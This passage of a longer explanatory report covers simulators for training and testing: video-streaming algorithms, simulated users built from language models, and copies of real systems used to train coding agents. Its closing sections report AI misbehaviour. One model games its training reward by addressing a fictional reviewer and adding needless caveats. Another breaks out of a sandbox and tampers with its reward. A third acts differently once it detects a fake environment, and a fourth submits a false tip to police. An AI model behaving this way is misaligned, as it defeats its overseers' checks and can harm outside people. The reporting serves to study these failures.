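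The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve. The other four algorithms used the picture quality of each available version, while Pensieve had only the bitrate and aimed to raise it. Even so, the buffer rule also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve.

The algorithms ranked differently in an emulator, which ran the real software over an artificial connection. When the researchers replayed connection speeds recorded by the US communications regulator, Pensieve stalled least. They also trained a version of Fugu in the emulator, but it did far worse than every other algorithm when tested with real viewers.

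Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on speeds recorded from Puffer's own viewers to test whether the earlier recordings had come from the wrong connections. In a month-long test in early 2020, the retrained version did better than before but still significantly worse than the buffer rule and Fugu. Replaying recorded speeds leaves out how a connection reacts. A large piece of video may travel at a different speed from a small one, and delays and competing traffic also vary.

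Training Pensieve directly on viewers would avoid the need for a simulator, but noise makes learning slow. The researchers calculated that it takes about two years of total viewing time to tell apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. Reinforcement learning depends on detecting many smaller differences. With about 60 people watching at a time, Puffer needed 12 days to collect two years of viewing. The researchers understood YouTube to have more than 60 million streams running at a time, enough to collect the same amount in about a second, but data from a single second would cover very few network conditions.

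### What Fugu learned

Fugu learns much less than Pensieve does. Its neural network predicts only how long a piece of a given size will take to arrive. Within seconds the piece has usually arrived and the server has the true time, so every piece sent adds a correct answer to the training data. Fugu needs no simulator for this. A conventional planning program then chooses versions for the next five pieces by maximising the expected sum of

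quality − |change in quality| − 100 × seconds stalled

The network gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of arrival time, which matters because of the heavy penalty for stalling. Suppose the buffer holds three seconds of video and the last piece had a quality of 15.5. A large piece with quality 17 has a 90% chance of arriving in one second and a 10% chance of taking four, so the expected stall is 0.1 seconds. Subtracting 1.5 for the change in quality and 10 for the expected stall gives it a score of 5.5. A small piece with quality 14 that always arrives in one second loses only the 1.5 for the change in quality and scores 12.5, so Fugu sends the small one. A program that used only the most likely arrival time would predict no stall, score the large piece at 15.5 and send it. When the researchers tried such a version on viewers, it stalled five times as much as the normal one, although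 this comparison used only 39 days of viewing.

Fugu still learns only from the version it sent, and the log doesn't show how long the other nine would have taken to send. Training on streams from all of Puffer's algorithms helps, because the algorithms choose different versions in similar situations. Fresh data mattered less than expected. The researchers retrained Fugu every day on the previous two weeks of data, but models trained months earlier did just as well.

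The news app could copy only part of this design. It can predict whether a reader will open a message within the hour and check the prediction soon afterwards. But Fugu's planner works because it can calculate stalls from the arrival time and the buffer with simple arithmetic, and the app has no similar way to calculate from whether a reader opened a message this morning whether they will cancel their subscription in June.

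### Gelato and the choice of recordings

A later policy, Gelato, did succeed on Puffer after training in simulation. In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained it by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 network recordings from Puffer. They had noticed that fewer than 6.5% of the recordings were slower than the highest-quality version of the video requires. On the rest, an algorithm can usually just send that version, so a learner that picks recordings at random spends most of its training on easy cases.

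Their remedy, Plume, chooses which recordings the simulator replays. It measures features of each recording, such as average speed and variability, and groups similar recordings. The simpler version then samples every group equally often. If there were two groups, with 94% and 6% of the recordings, the smaller group's share of training would rise from 6% to 50%. A more elaborate version prioritizes groups where the policy seems to have the most room to improve.

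Patel and colleagues ran Gelato on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, using the simpler version of Plume. Viewers watched 58.9 years of video across all the algorithms they compared. Gelato stalled 81% less than the buffer rule and 78% less than Fugu, and its picture quality was higher by 0.15 and 0.12 dB, respectively. They report that it was the first algorithm on Puffer to achieve statistically significant improvements in both stalling and quality. Fugu's picture quality was steadier, varying by 0.53 dB against Gelato's 0.77. They compared Gelato with a fixed February version of Fugu, apparently one of the old versions that had done as well as the daily retrained one in 2019, but nobody had shown that it would still do so three years later.

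Plume accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers also trained a version of Gelato on randomly chosen recordings and compared both versions with CausalSim, an algorithm that other researchers had tuned in simulation. The random version stalled 45% less than CausalSim, and the Plume version stalled 75% less. Picture quality was 0.27 dB higher than CausalSim's with the random version and 0.28 dB higher with the Plume version. Choosing recordings with Plume instead of at random therefore cut stalling by roughly another half but barely changed picture quality.

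Training in simulation therefore didn't make Pensieve's poor result inevitable. Using recordings from the right platform doesn't explain Gelato's success, since the retrained Pensieve also had Puffer recordings. Gelato's reward was based on picture quality, its inputs included the size and quality of upcoming pieces, and its network had a different design. In simulation, Plume also improved Pensieve, but not to Gelato's level, which suggests that these differences matter. No live experiment has tested their effects separately. Patel and colleagues write that Plume doesn't address the sim-to-real gap, because it changes which recordings the simulator plays, not how it plays them.

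Replaying records works better for streaming than for news. A connection's speed depends mostly on things the algorithm doesn't control, so a recording of it shows roughly how fast any version of the video would have arrived. But a record of a reader opening a politics message doesn't show what she would have done with a science message. Gelato's success is therefore much better evidence for simulated connections than for simulated readers.

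The problem of easy cases also arises in the news app, where only one reader in a thousand unsubscribes on a given day. A simulator could show the learner more readers who are close to leaving. The team would then have to evaluate the finished policy on the normal mix of readers, or the predicted unsubscribe rate would be far too high.

### Checking a simulator before relying on it

A team can check its simulator against A/B tests it has already run. For each test, it fits the simulator to data from before the test, simulates both versions, and compares the predicted difference with the measured one. Reproducing the old policy's figures is a weaker check, because the team fitted the simulator to those figures. Google's simulated users passed this weaker check, with session lengths close to those in the log.

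Hsu and colleagues then tried a new policy that favoured artists the user was likely to select. They had fitted the simulator only to data from the previous policy. The table gives changes relative to the previous policy, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 simulated | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
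| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the launch figures than the A/B test did, but its narrow intervals reflect only chance variation in which simulated users it drew. Simulating 200 million users would make the intervals tiny without correcting any mistake in the user model. The launch figures also have a weakness, because they compare users before and after the change without random assignment. Only the fall in artists shown really tested the simulator, because for artists selected, a prediction of no change would also have been inside the launch interval.

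The next step is to predict the result of an A/B test and record the prediction before running the test, so that the team can't adjust the simulator until it matches the result. Hsu and colleagues simulated three new versions of their policy and ran a live test of the one that did best. Its simulated gain in selection rate was 1.15%, with an interval from −1.71% to 4.01%, and its gain in the live test was 2.06%. Google launched that version. The other two versions never reached users, so nobody knows whether one of them was better. Occasionally running a live test of a rejected version would show how often simulation leads the team to reject a better one.

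A simulator can pass both checks and still fail on a policy that does something new. Hsu and colleagues expect useful predictions only if the logged data are reasonably varied and the new policy isn't radically different from earlier ones. A team can check this by counting how many similar situations and actions the log contains for each step of a simulated history. In the news app, ten science messages in a row would fail this check, even though each message would pass on its own.

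Another way to find such gaps is to fit two different user models to the same log and run the new policy in both. The two explanations of the falling open rate, boredom and permanent loss, would agree until a policy gave readers a day off. If the models disagree about an action, the team can collect real data on it in a small test or forbid the policy to use it. Agreement is less informative when the models are alike, since they may share a mistake. (Roboticists vary the physics of their simulators for a related reason, and language models that play users need checks of their own.)

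Finally, the team should check whether the simulator ranks several policies in the same order as live tests do. Google's researchers varied λ, which sets how much weight the policy gives to covering the whole range of artists rather than showing likely favourites. They simulated nine values of λ and tested three of them live, then compared the simulation with the full live data and with three shorter periods from it. The figures are changes in artists selected, relative to the production setting of λ = 0.1.

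| | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, first period | +0.71% | +1.60% | +1.17% |
| Live, second period | +1.62% | +0.54% | +0.52% |
| Live, third period | −2.11% | +0.07% | +0.61% |
| All live data | −0.12% | +0.75% | +0.79% |
| Simulation | +0.07% | +0.84% | +2.35% |

The simulation ranked the three settings in the same order as the full live data, even though its estimate for λ = 0.2 was three times too high. Only one of the shorter periods gave the same order. The match is weak evidence because the margins of error run from 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points, while the top two settings differ by 0.04 points in the full data. A random ordering of three policies would also be right one time in six. The researchers call the test imperfect and treat the match as informal. A more convincing check would use policies that clearly differed in live tests, including some that did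 badly.

The simulator should also rank algorithms correctly for the users most likely to have a bad experience. On Puffer, slow connections made up 14% of viewing time and 83% of the stalls. A simulator that ranked algorithms correctly for the other 86% of viewing time could still give the top rank to the one that stalls most often.

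## Language models as stand-ins for users

Google's simulated listeners only had to select artists, skip them or stop. A person talking to a chatbot writes sentences, leaves things out and loses patience, and a table of click probabilities can't reproduce this behavior. Developers therefore use language models to simulate the users.

Developers can simulate a user with a language model in two ways. A role-player is a general-purpose language model given an instruction such as "you are a customer who wants to return an air purifier". It needs no data about real users, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the usual choice in research on training assistants. A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on messages people wrote to chatbots, so that it learns to predict the person's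 next message rather than the chatbot's reply.

Simulated users write the user's side of the conversation, and afterwards they can grade the system by filling in the feedback form a customer would get. In reinforcement learning, their messages determine which situations the learner encounters, and their grades can supply the reward. A simulator may do one of these tasks much better than the other.

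### 451 people in the simulator's place

The most direct check is to have real people play the user in place of the simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with τ-bench, a standard test for customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as changing a flight, and gives the agent a database and company rules to follow. The researchers recruited 451 people online to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three different people for each task. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, so only the user changed.

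They summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D1 to D4 score four kinds of behaviour: style, the way users give out information, their questions and doubts, and their reactions to errors. Each score averages several measures. With M for the simulator's figure on a measure and H for the human one, the score is

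100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for the model GPT-4o. These rates give a score of 100 × 2 / 30, or about 7 out of 100. ECE, the calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success with simulated customers and with real ones across five bands of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's feedback matches people's.

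The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A realistic ceiling is 92.7, which the three groups of participants scored when the researchers compared them with one another. The overall score is an average of six scores and can hide large differences between them. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 88 for calibration but only 45 for style. Style may not matter much to a team that wants to know how often its agent succeeds, but it should matter to a team training an agent on the simulator's messages.

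All four behavioural gaps make the agent's work look different from what it is with people:

- Simulators are wordier and more polite. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of turns, people in 15.3%.
- They volunteer information. One person returning an air purifier took eight turns and gave details only when the agent asked, while GPT-4o finished the same task in three.
- They express the wrong amount of doubt. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of turns, twice the human rate. UserLM-8B, a small model fine-tuned on people's messages, hedged in only 3.0%.
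- They seldom push back. When the agent opened the wrong booking, the human customer repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised, then asked for three bags on a trip that the agent had just said was a different one.

(The figures come from matching words and phrases across all turns, so they don't show what a user did straight after an error.)

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". A team testing with the simulator that gave the highest success rate would see about two fifths fewer failures than with real customers. The agent did worse with the four specialised simulators than with people, but those simulators weren't more realistic. The researchers blame their poor handling of complicated instructions, and UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

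The ratings were also too generous. The researchers looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. It rated the agent 1.11 steps higher than people did on a three-step scale for how human the agent seemed, a gap of more than half the scale's width. It also overstated how willing customers would be to use the agent again, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had finished the task.

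The benchmark's automatic reward, which checks the final state of the database, often differed from people's judgments. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and they judged the task unfinished or only partly done in 33% of those that passed. Some participants may have been mistaken about what the agent had changed, and other researchers have found faults in the benchmark's tasks. Even so, an agent trained on that check alone would learn little about whether customers were satisfied.

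The researchers also tried telling the role-player to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, they asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and get frustrated. Politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But hedging rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial shows that correcting known habits can make others worse, though it is too small to rule out that better instructions could work.

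### What a paid customer can't decide

The 451 participants were also playing customers. They lived in the United States, most spoke English as their first language, and none owned the air purifier. Someone paid to pretend to return it has no reason to give up because the return is too much trouble. Comparing a simulator with paid participants can therefore show whether it talks like a customer, but provides little evidence of whether it gives up when a real customer would.

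*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared customers simulated by language models with real customers, who could leave the conversation. The real conversations came from a Chinese matchmaking service that had a language model talk to potential customers, and 793 of the 2,790 conversations ended in a verified payment. Chen gave the simulators each real conversation up to a certain point and asked for the customer's next message. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

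The simulated messages scored 0.40 too high for people who never paid, but only 0.09 too high for people who later did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the messages checked and weighed up the purchase in 21.9%, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5% and weighed it up in 40.1%. The errors were mostly cases where someone who was losing interest was simulated as still considering the purchase, and rarely cases where a non-buyer was simulated as buying.

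Part of this contrast would appear even with a perfect simulator. Suppose at some point in the conversation half of all customers write "not now" and never pay, and the other half ask about the price and pay. A perfect simulator is given only the conversation so far, so it produces each message half the time for every customer. Its simulated customers will then seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and not keen enough compared with the buyers. But Chen's simulated customers were too keen compared with both groups, which is a real error.

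Chen tried to fix the problem by telling the model that the simulated customer could be bored or impatient. This cut the overall error to a fifth but left the difference between buyers and non-buyers almost as large. Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem, but the result could equally mean that the prompt solved much of it and that the rest depends on things nobody could tell from the conversation.

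Chen also found that 75% of simulated customers weighed up the offer after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real ones, a gap that is harder to explain away. A sales agent trained with these simulated customers would learn that pitching works. This is one preprint about one unusual service, and a language model did the labelling, although a second labelling model found a similar gap. Still, a news app should worry most about this error, because its main risk is readers who leave without saying anything.

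### Training an assistant and asking people about it

A simulator's realism matters to developers mainly because it affects the system they train with it, so Suh and colleagues judged simulators by the assistants they produced. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), changing only the simulated user each copy talked to. Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges. Two other language models then scored how well the assistant had met the user's goal, and the average score was the reward.

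All the main simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter model. The first simply role-played a user. The second began with a real person's message and role-played the rest, and the third had a persona, such as an impatient user. The researchers fine-tuned the last one on people's messages in WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations.

In the user study, the researchers randomly assigned each of 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list, then saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the better one at each of at least five turns. The last column below gives the results. The column before it gives results from WildBench, a set of real requests on which language models checked each answer against a list of criteria. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

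| Simulated user in training | Score with the plain role-player | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Win rate over the untrained assistant, WildBench | Win rate over the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-player with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | Not tested |
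| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the plain role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for it over the untrained assistant (the 95% interval for its win rate was 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons (54.3% to 61.8%) and the one trained with the role-player in 57.3% (53.4% to 61.1%). This gain is modest, but it was measured with real people, which few studies of simulated users have done.

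A team that watched only the training score would have called both runs a success. They could have spotted the problem earlier in the column for the fine-tuned simulator, where the assistant trained with the role-player falls almost 10 points behind. Suh and colleagues suggest testing every assistant with simulators it didn't train with, as a cheap check before involving people. The gap between the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and one trained with a role-player also widened as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer, so testing only single replies would understate it.

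### Why a predictable user teaches the wrong lesson

In reinforcement learning terms, the user is the environment. The assistant acts by replying, and the user's next message determines the situation it faces next. When a language model plays the user, its messages are predictable, so the assistant practises on a narrow set of situations and can do well by fitting its replies to them.

Here is an invented example. An assistant can write a draft immediately or ask a question first. A draft earns 9 points if the request was complete and 4 if something was missing. Asking first always earns 7, because the answer fills the gap but costs the user some time. If the simulated user's requests are complete 95% of the time, drafting immediately earns

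0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 4 = 8.75

so the assistant learns never to ask. If only 40% of real people's requests are complete, the same habit earns

0.40 × 9 + 0.60 × 4 = 6

and the assistant should have asked. The training worked perfectly and produced the worse policy. More training with the same simulated user would only make the habit firmer.

Using a larger model to role-play users doesn't help much. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona role-player with a stronger one of 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant met 59.2% of the WildBench criteria instead of 57.7%, a difference within the margin of error. They think a stronger model writes more fluently, but no more like the people who use chatbots. Fine-tuned simulators did improve with size. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the criteria, presumably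 because a larger model can reproduce more of the variety in what people write.

These results come from small assistants, and the study with people covered only writing. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on who asked. The fine-tuned simulator also learned from people using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. People write differently to an assistant that understands them better, so such a simulator becomes outdated as the assistant improves.

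### The range of people a simulator leaves out

A simulator can write believable messages and still represent only one kind of person. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how well simulators match the range of real users' behavior. They took 10,000 real conversations from WildChat, half about coding and half about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, such as how much background they gave and how they reacted to answers. The researchers then sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

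With P(c) for the share of real users in group c and Q(c) for the share of simulated ones, one of their measures is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_c P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

One measure of the gap between real and simulated users is large when simulated users rarely do things that real users often do. Swapping the two distributions gives a measure of behaviour that is common in simulated users but rare in real ones. A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, covers both errors and is 0 when the distributions are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing.

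On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, but it failed to reproduce people who write short, businesslike orders. It instead produced users who greet the assistant and thank it warmly. Larger models again did not reliably do better, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters came closer to real users than one with 70 billion.

The fine-tuned UserLM-8B was the closest on writing, although it had scored badly in the customer-service study. Mehri and colleagues advise caution about this result because the model had trained on the same collection of conversations they used for the test. The tasks also differ, since someone chatting about a poem can say almost anything, while an airline customer has to keep giving the same booking number over ten turns, which a small model does badly. A team therefore has to check a simulator on its own product instead of relying on a general ranking.

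Nearly a third of the comparisons between simulators gave a divergence below 0.10, so many simulators are much closer to each other than to people. If three simulators all favor a new version, they may have the same flaw. Mixing models that behave differently helps a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Roboticists vary friction in their simulations for much the same reason, but a mixture of language models still covers only the behavior that language models produce.

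### Simulated shoppers and past A/B tests

Users of shops and feeds mostly click, and there are large records of their clicks. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such records. The model first learned to predict the page that follows each action. Then, for each choice a real shopper had made, it generated three alternatives and used where they led to explain why the shopper's choice was better. Finally, it trained on these explanations together with the real choices.

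On a set of real shopping sessions, the trained model predicted the shopper's exact next action 51% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-4.1 given only a prompt. Errors on individual actions can cancel out over a session. The model's simulated shoppers viewed 5.1 pages per session, compared with 5.3 for real shoppers, and their purchase rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the real rate. The study also reports high scores for human-likeness, but these deserve less weight because GPT-4o assigned them.

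The researchers then tested the simulators against 55 past A/B tests from a large food recommendation platform. Each test had compared several recommendation methods by the average number of pages people visited. The researchers simulated the same methods and compared the resulting ranking with the real one, a check a team should run on any simulator. A version of AlignUSER with an added memory had a significantly higher rank correlation than the other simulators they compared.

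This is better evidence than a realism rating, because the real outcomes came from people who didn't know about the simulation. But managers most need to know how often the simulator picked the winner, which a rank correlation over 55 tests doesn't measure, and whether visitors were satisfied. Page visits don't settle that, because people may visit more pages when they enjoy browsing or when they can't find what they want. Bougie and colleagues warn that their model may do badly in situations real visitors rarely reach, and that news reading and social feeds may require longer memory and planning. They recommend using synthetic users to supplement real feedback, not replace it.

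Other groups are making similar comparisons. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) covers 40 tests of clicks and subscriptions. It finds that the source of the personas matters, though personas built from public records of behaviour in a similar field did about as well as those built from the platform's own data. *SimGym* (2026) gives agents personas based on real traffic, has them use a shop through a browser, and compares the results with those of live tests. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) uses the simulation as a forecast to assist a live test. This seems safer because real users still supply the outcome.

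Simulated users are cheaper than people but not free. Bougie and colleagues put the computing cost of 1,000 interactions at $6 to $8, excluding the original training, and at $16 to $21 for two older simulators that call GPT-4o. If one daily notification counts as one interaction, a week's test on 100,000 simulated readers of the news app would cost roughly $4,200 to $5,600. The test would easily be worth that if it saved a few hundred real subscribers. Training a policy on ten million simulated decisions would cost $60,000 to $80,000, and at that price a team may prefer a simple statistical model of its readers.

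### Simulating a whole platform

People on a social platform also react to each other, so some researchers fill an imitation platform with language models that act as users. They can then change every simulated user's feed and observe the effects without altering a real person's feed.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, tested ways to get people to engage with reliable news. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 13,835 users, each with an age, gender and education drawn from real population figures. In each of 20 rounds, a simulated user saw 40 real Twitter posts and chose what to like, comment on, repost or follow. The table shows what share of these actions concerned news.

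| Feed | Share of actions on news |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two added under a celebrity's name | 15.0% |
| Two added near the top | 40.8% |

The researchers compared the effect of adding news with the effect found in an earlier experiment on people. Both effects went in the same direction, and the gain for each extra share of news in the feed was similar. But the earlier experiment measured how much news people watched, not what they liked or reposted. It also provides no evidence on the most striking result, the 40.8% for posts near the top.

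There is good reason to doubt that result. People favour the top of a feed partly because they stop scrolling, but the simulated users received all 40 posts at once and couldn't stop early, so the effect must come from how the model handles a long list. The team also dropped the 1,165 of its 15,000 simulated users who never did anything, while a real platform has many people who only read. Li and colleagues propose the method for choosing what to test on people next, and it is useful for that. The result gives a reason to try moving news up the feed, but no basis for predicting how much difference that would make.

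Most such simulations have had weaker checks. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis", in which many studies only ask human raters whether the output looks plausible or compare overall statistics. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) warns that a simulated population can produce believable clusters or polarisation without being a reliable model of real people. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) calls for measuring realism before drawing conclusions.

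*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) tests its simulation more thoroughly than most. It simulates a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, and compares the result with 30 separate 30-day periods of the real forum. The comparison covers how active users are, who replies to whom, and what they write. A close match would show that the simulation can reproduce the forum as it was, but not how the same users would behave under a different ranking, because the records cover only the site that existed.

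### What a team can decide with them

The case for simulated users is strongest for tests that should not involve real people at all. A simulated user can describe a suicidal crisis to an untested chatbot a thousand times without anyone being hurt by a bad answer. Simulated users are also available at night and can repeat the same conversation after every change to the software. Asking 451 people again for each new version would be slow and expensive.

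The evidence supports treating an assistant's failures with simulated users as more informative than its successes. Language models playing users are mostly patient and forthcoming, so an assistant that fails with them will probably fail with people, but one that succeeds may still fail with less cooperative people. The transcript of a failure still needs checking, because a simulated customer that invents a booking number can make any agent fail.

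Suppose the news app adds a chatbot for questions about subscriptions. Simulated users would be of very different value for each of the team's decisions:

| Decision | Are simulated users enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a chatbot that repeats itself or breaks a written rule | Yes | A person can confirm the fault in the transcript |
| Drop the worst of many candidates | Usually | Large failures with easy users rarely disappear with harder ones |
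| Choose between two close candidates | No | The simulators' own errors are larger than the difference |
| Check that unsubscribes stay below 0.12% a day | No | The limit needs an accurate rate, and role-players leave too seldom |
| Train the chatbot | Only with a simulator based on real messages | Training with a plain role-player brought no gain with people |
| Launch | No | Nobody has yet seen how subscribers react |

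The fifth row assumes that people test the chatbot afterwards, as they did in the 283-person study. If the app already has enough conversations with real subscribers, it might also train on them directly.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that a team comparing agents run every task with simulators, then have people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each area, and check whether the ranking holds. With 200 human conversations, a success rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an inflation of 14 points like the one in their study, but distinguishing two chatbots that are 3 points apart takes many more people.

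## Training software agents in copies of real systems

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions about subscriptions, which deals mostly with people, a coding agent deals mostly with other software, so its developers can copy almost everything it uses.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give this as one reason reinforcement learning works so well for coding. They develop Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding assistant.

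### The parts of a copy

Suppose the news app's developers want an agent that repairs bugs. They take a snapshot of the code from just before a programmer fixed a known bug, with the libraries it needs and a database of invented readers. Scripted services replace everything outside the app. For example, a fake payment provider accepts one test card, and a fake mail server stores messages without sending them. When the agent finishes, a scoring program runs tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A reset deletes the copy and restores the snapshot for the next attempt.

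Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* is an interview with Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure. Dzhulgakov says each attempt is an entire agent session, with perhaps 50 turns over five to ten minutes or longer. At ten minutes per session, a thousand copies running in parallel would complete 144,000 sessions a day.

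The reset also makes comparison easier. A common training method lets the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward rᵢ with the group's average r̄:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If two of eight attempts pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempts get +0.75 and the others get −0.25. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. All eight attempts start from identical files, so none has an easier bug to fix.

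Long sessions do make the training data slightly off-policy, because Cursor's training produces a new version of the model every five to fifteen minutes, while sessions begun with an older version are still running. Dzhulgakov guesses that this reduces learning by a few percent, which is a smaller loss than leaving expensive processors idle.

### What the copy leaves out

In a copied repository, no colleague edits the same file while the agent works. The team can add a simulated user, but simulated users have their own weaknesses. Copied web pages don't change, so an agent never encounters a redesigned form or a newly broken link. Unchanging pages do make scoring easier, because the cheapest flight on a stored page stays the cheapest, while an answer key for the live web would soon be out of date.

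Real consequences are harder to add to the copy. If an agent emails all 10 million readers, the messages just go to a folder, and if it deletes the reader database, the next reset restores it. If the tests check only whether the bug is fixed, an agent that fixes it earns the same reward whether or not it also does this kind of damage. The team has to anticipate such damage and write separate checks for it.

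A copy of a real system also has no users to complain when a model cheats. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had this problem in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a model in training began addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

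By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Automatic checks had flagged some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

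To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. It then put the model in simulated security incidents, where another language model made up the result of every command. The trained model tended to break out of its sandbox (the simulated closed environment around it) and attack simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

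The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the flawed environments caused the change. But Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a few bad ones are mixed into a large, mostly sound collection. Anthropic also tested the model only in simulations, where it may behave differently than in real use.

### When the model can tell

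Cassano reports such a difference at Cursor. He says a model can sometimes detect whether its environment is fake, and behaves differently in training than in production. In the fake environment, it tries tricks it has learned to get a higher reward. He gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happens or how much it matters.

The mechanism requires nothing mysterious. A policy's choice depends on everything the model can see, including clues such as a mail server that answers instantly or a repository where nobody else ever makes a change. Let z stand for these clues. Training in copies directly shapes only

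π(a | s, z = copy)

while users get π(a | s, z = live), which depends on how much of the training carries over. Testing in another copy measures the wrong one of the two, and running more of those tests only measures it more precisely. A team can remove suspected clues one at a time to see whether the behaviour changes, or compare similar tasks in the copy and in real use.

### A closed copy or a live connection

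Making the copy more realistic eventually means connecting it to something real. The choices look roughly like this:

| Environment | What the agent can practise | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with scripted services | Code, files and the services somebody has rebuilt | Nobody, as long as the barrier holds |
| Closed, with stored web pages | Also searching and reading, on pages as they once were | Nobody, as long as the barrier holds |
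| Live web, reading only | Also pages that change | Site owners, if the agent overloads a site or the read-only limit fails |
| Live web, with forms and accounts | Nearly everything a person does online | Anyone who receives the result |

*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from the last row. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, though there was no description. Its instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions, among other things, but not forms in general. A spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator saw it. In a closed copy, the tip would not have left the copy. On the live web, a filter that blocked every submission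 except to approved addresses would have worked better than a list of forbidden actions, because such a list covers only the actions its writers anticipated.

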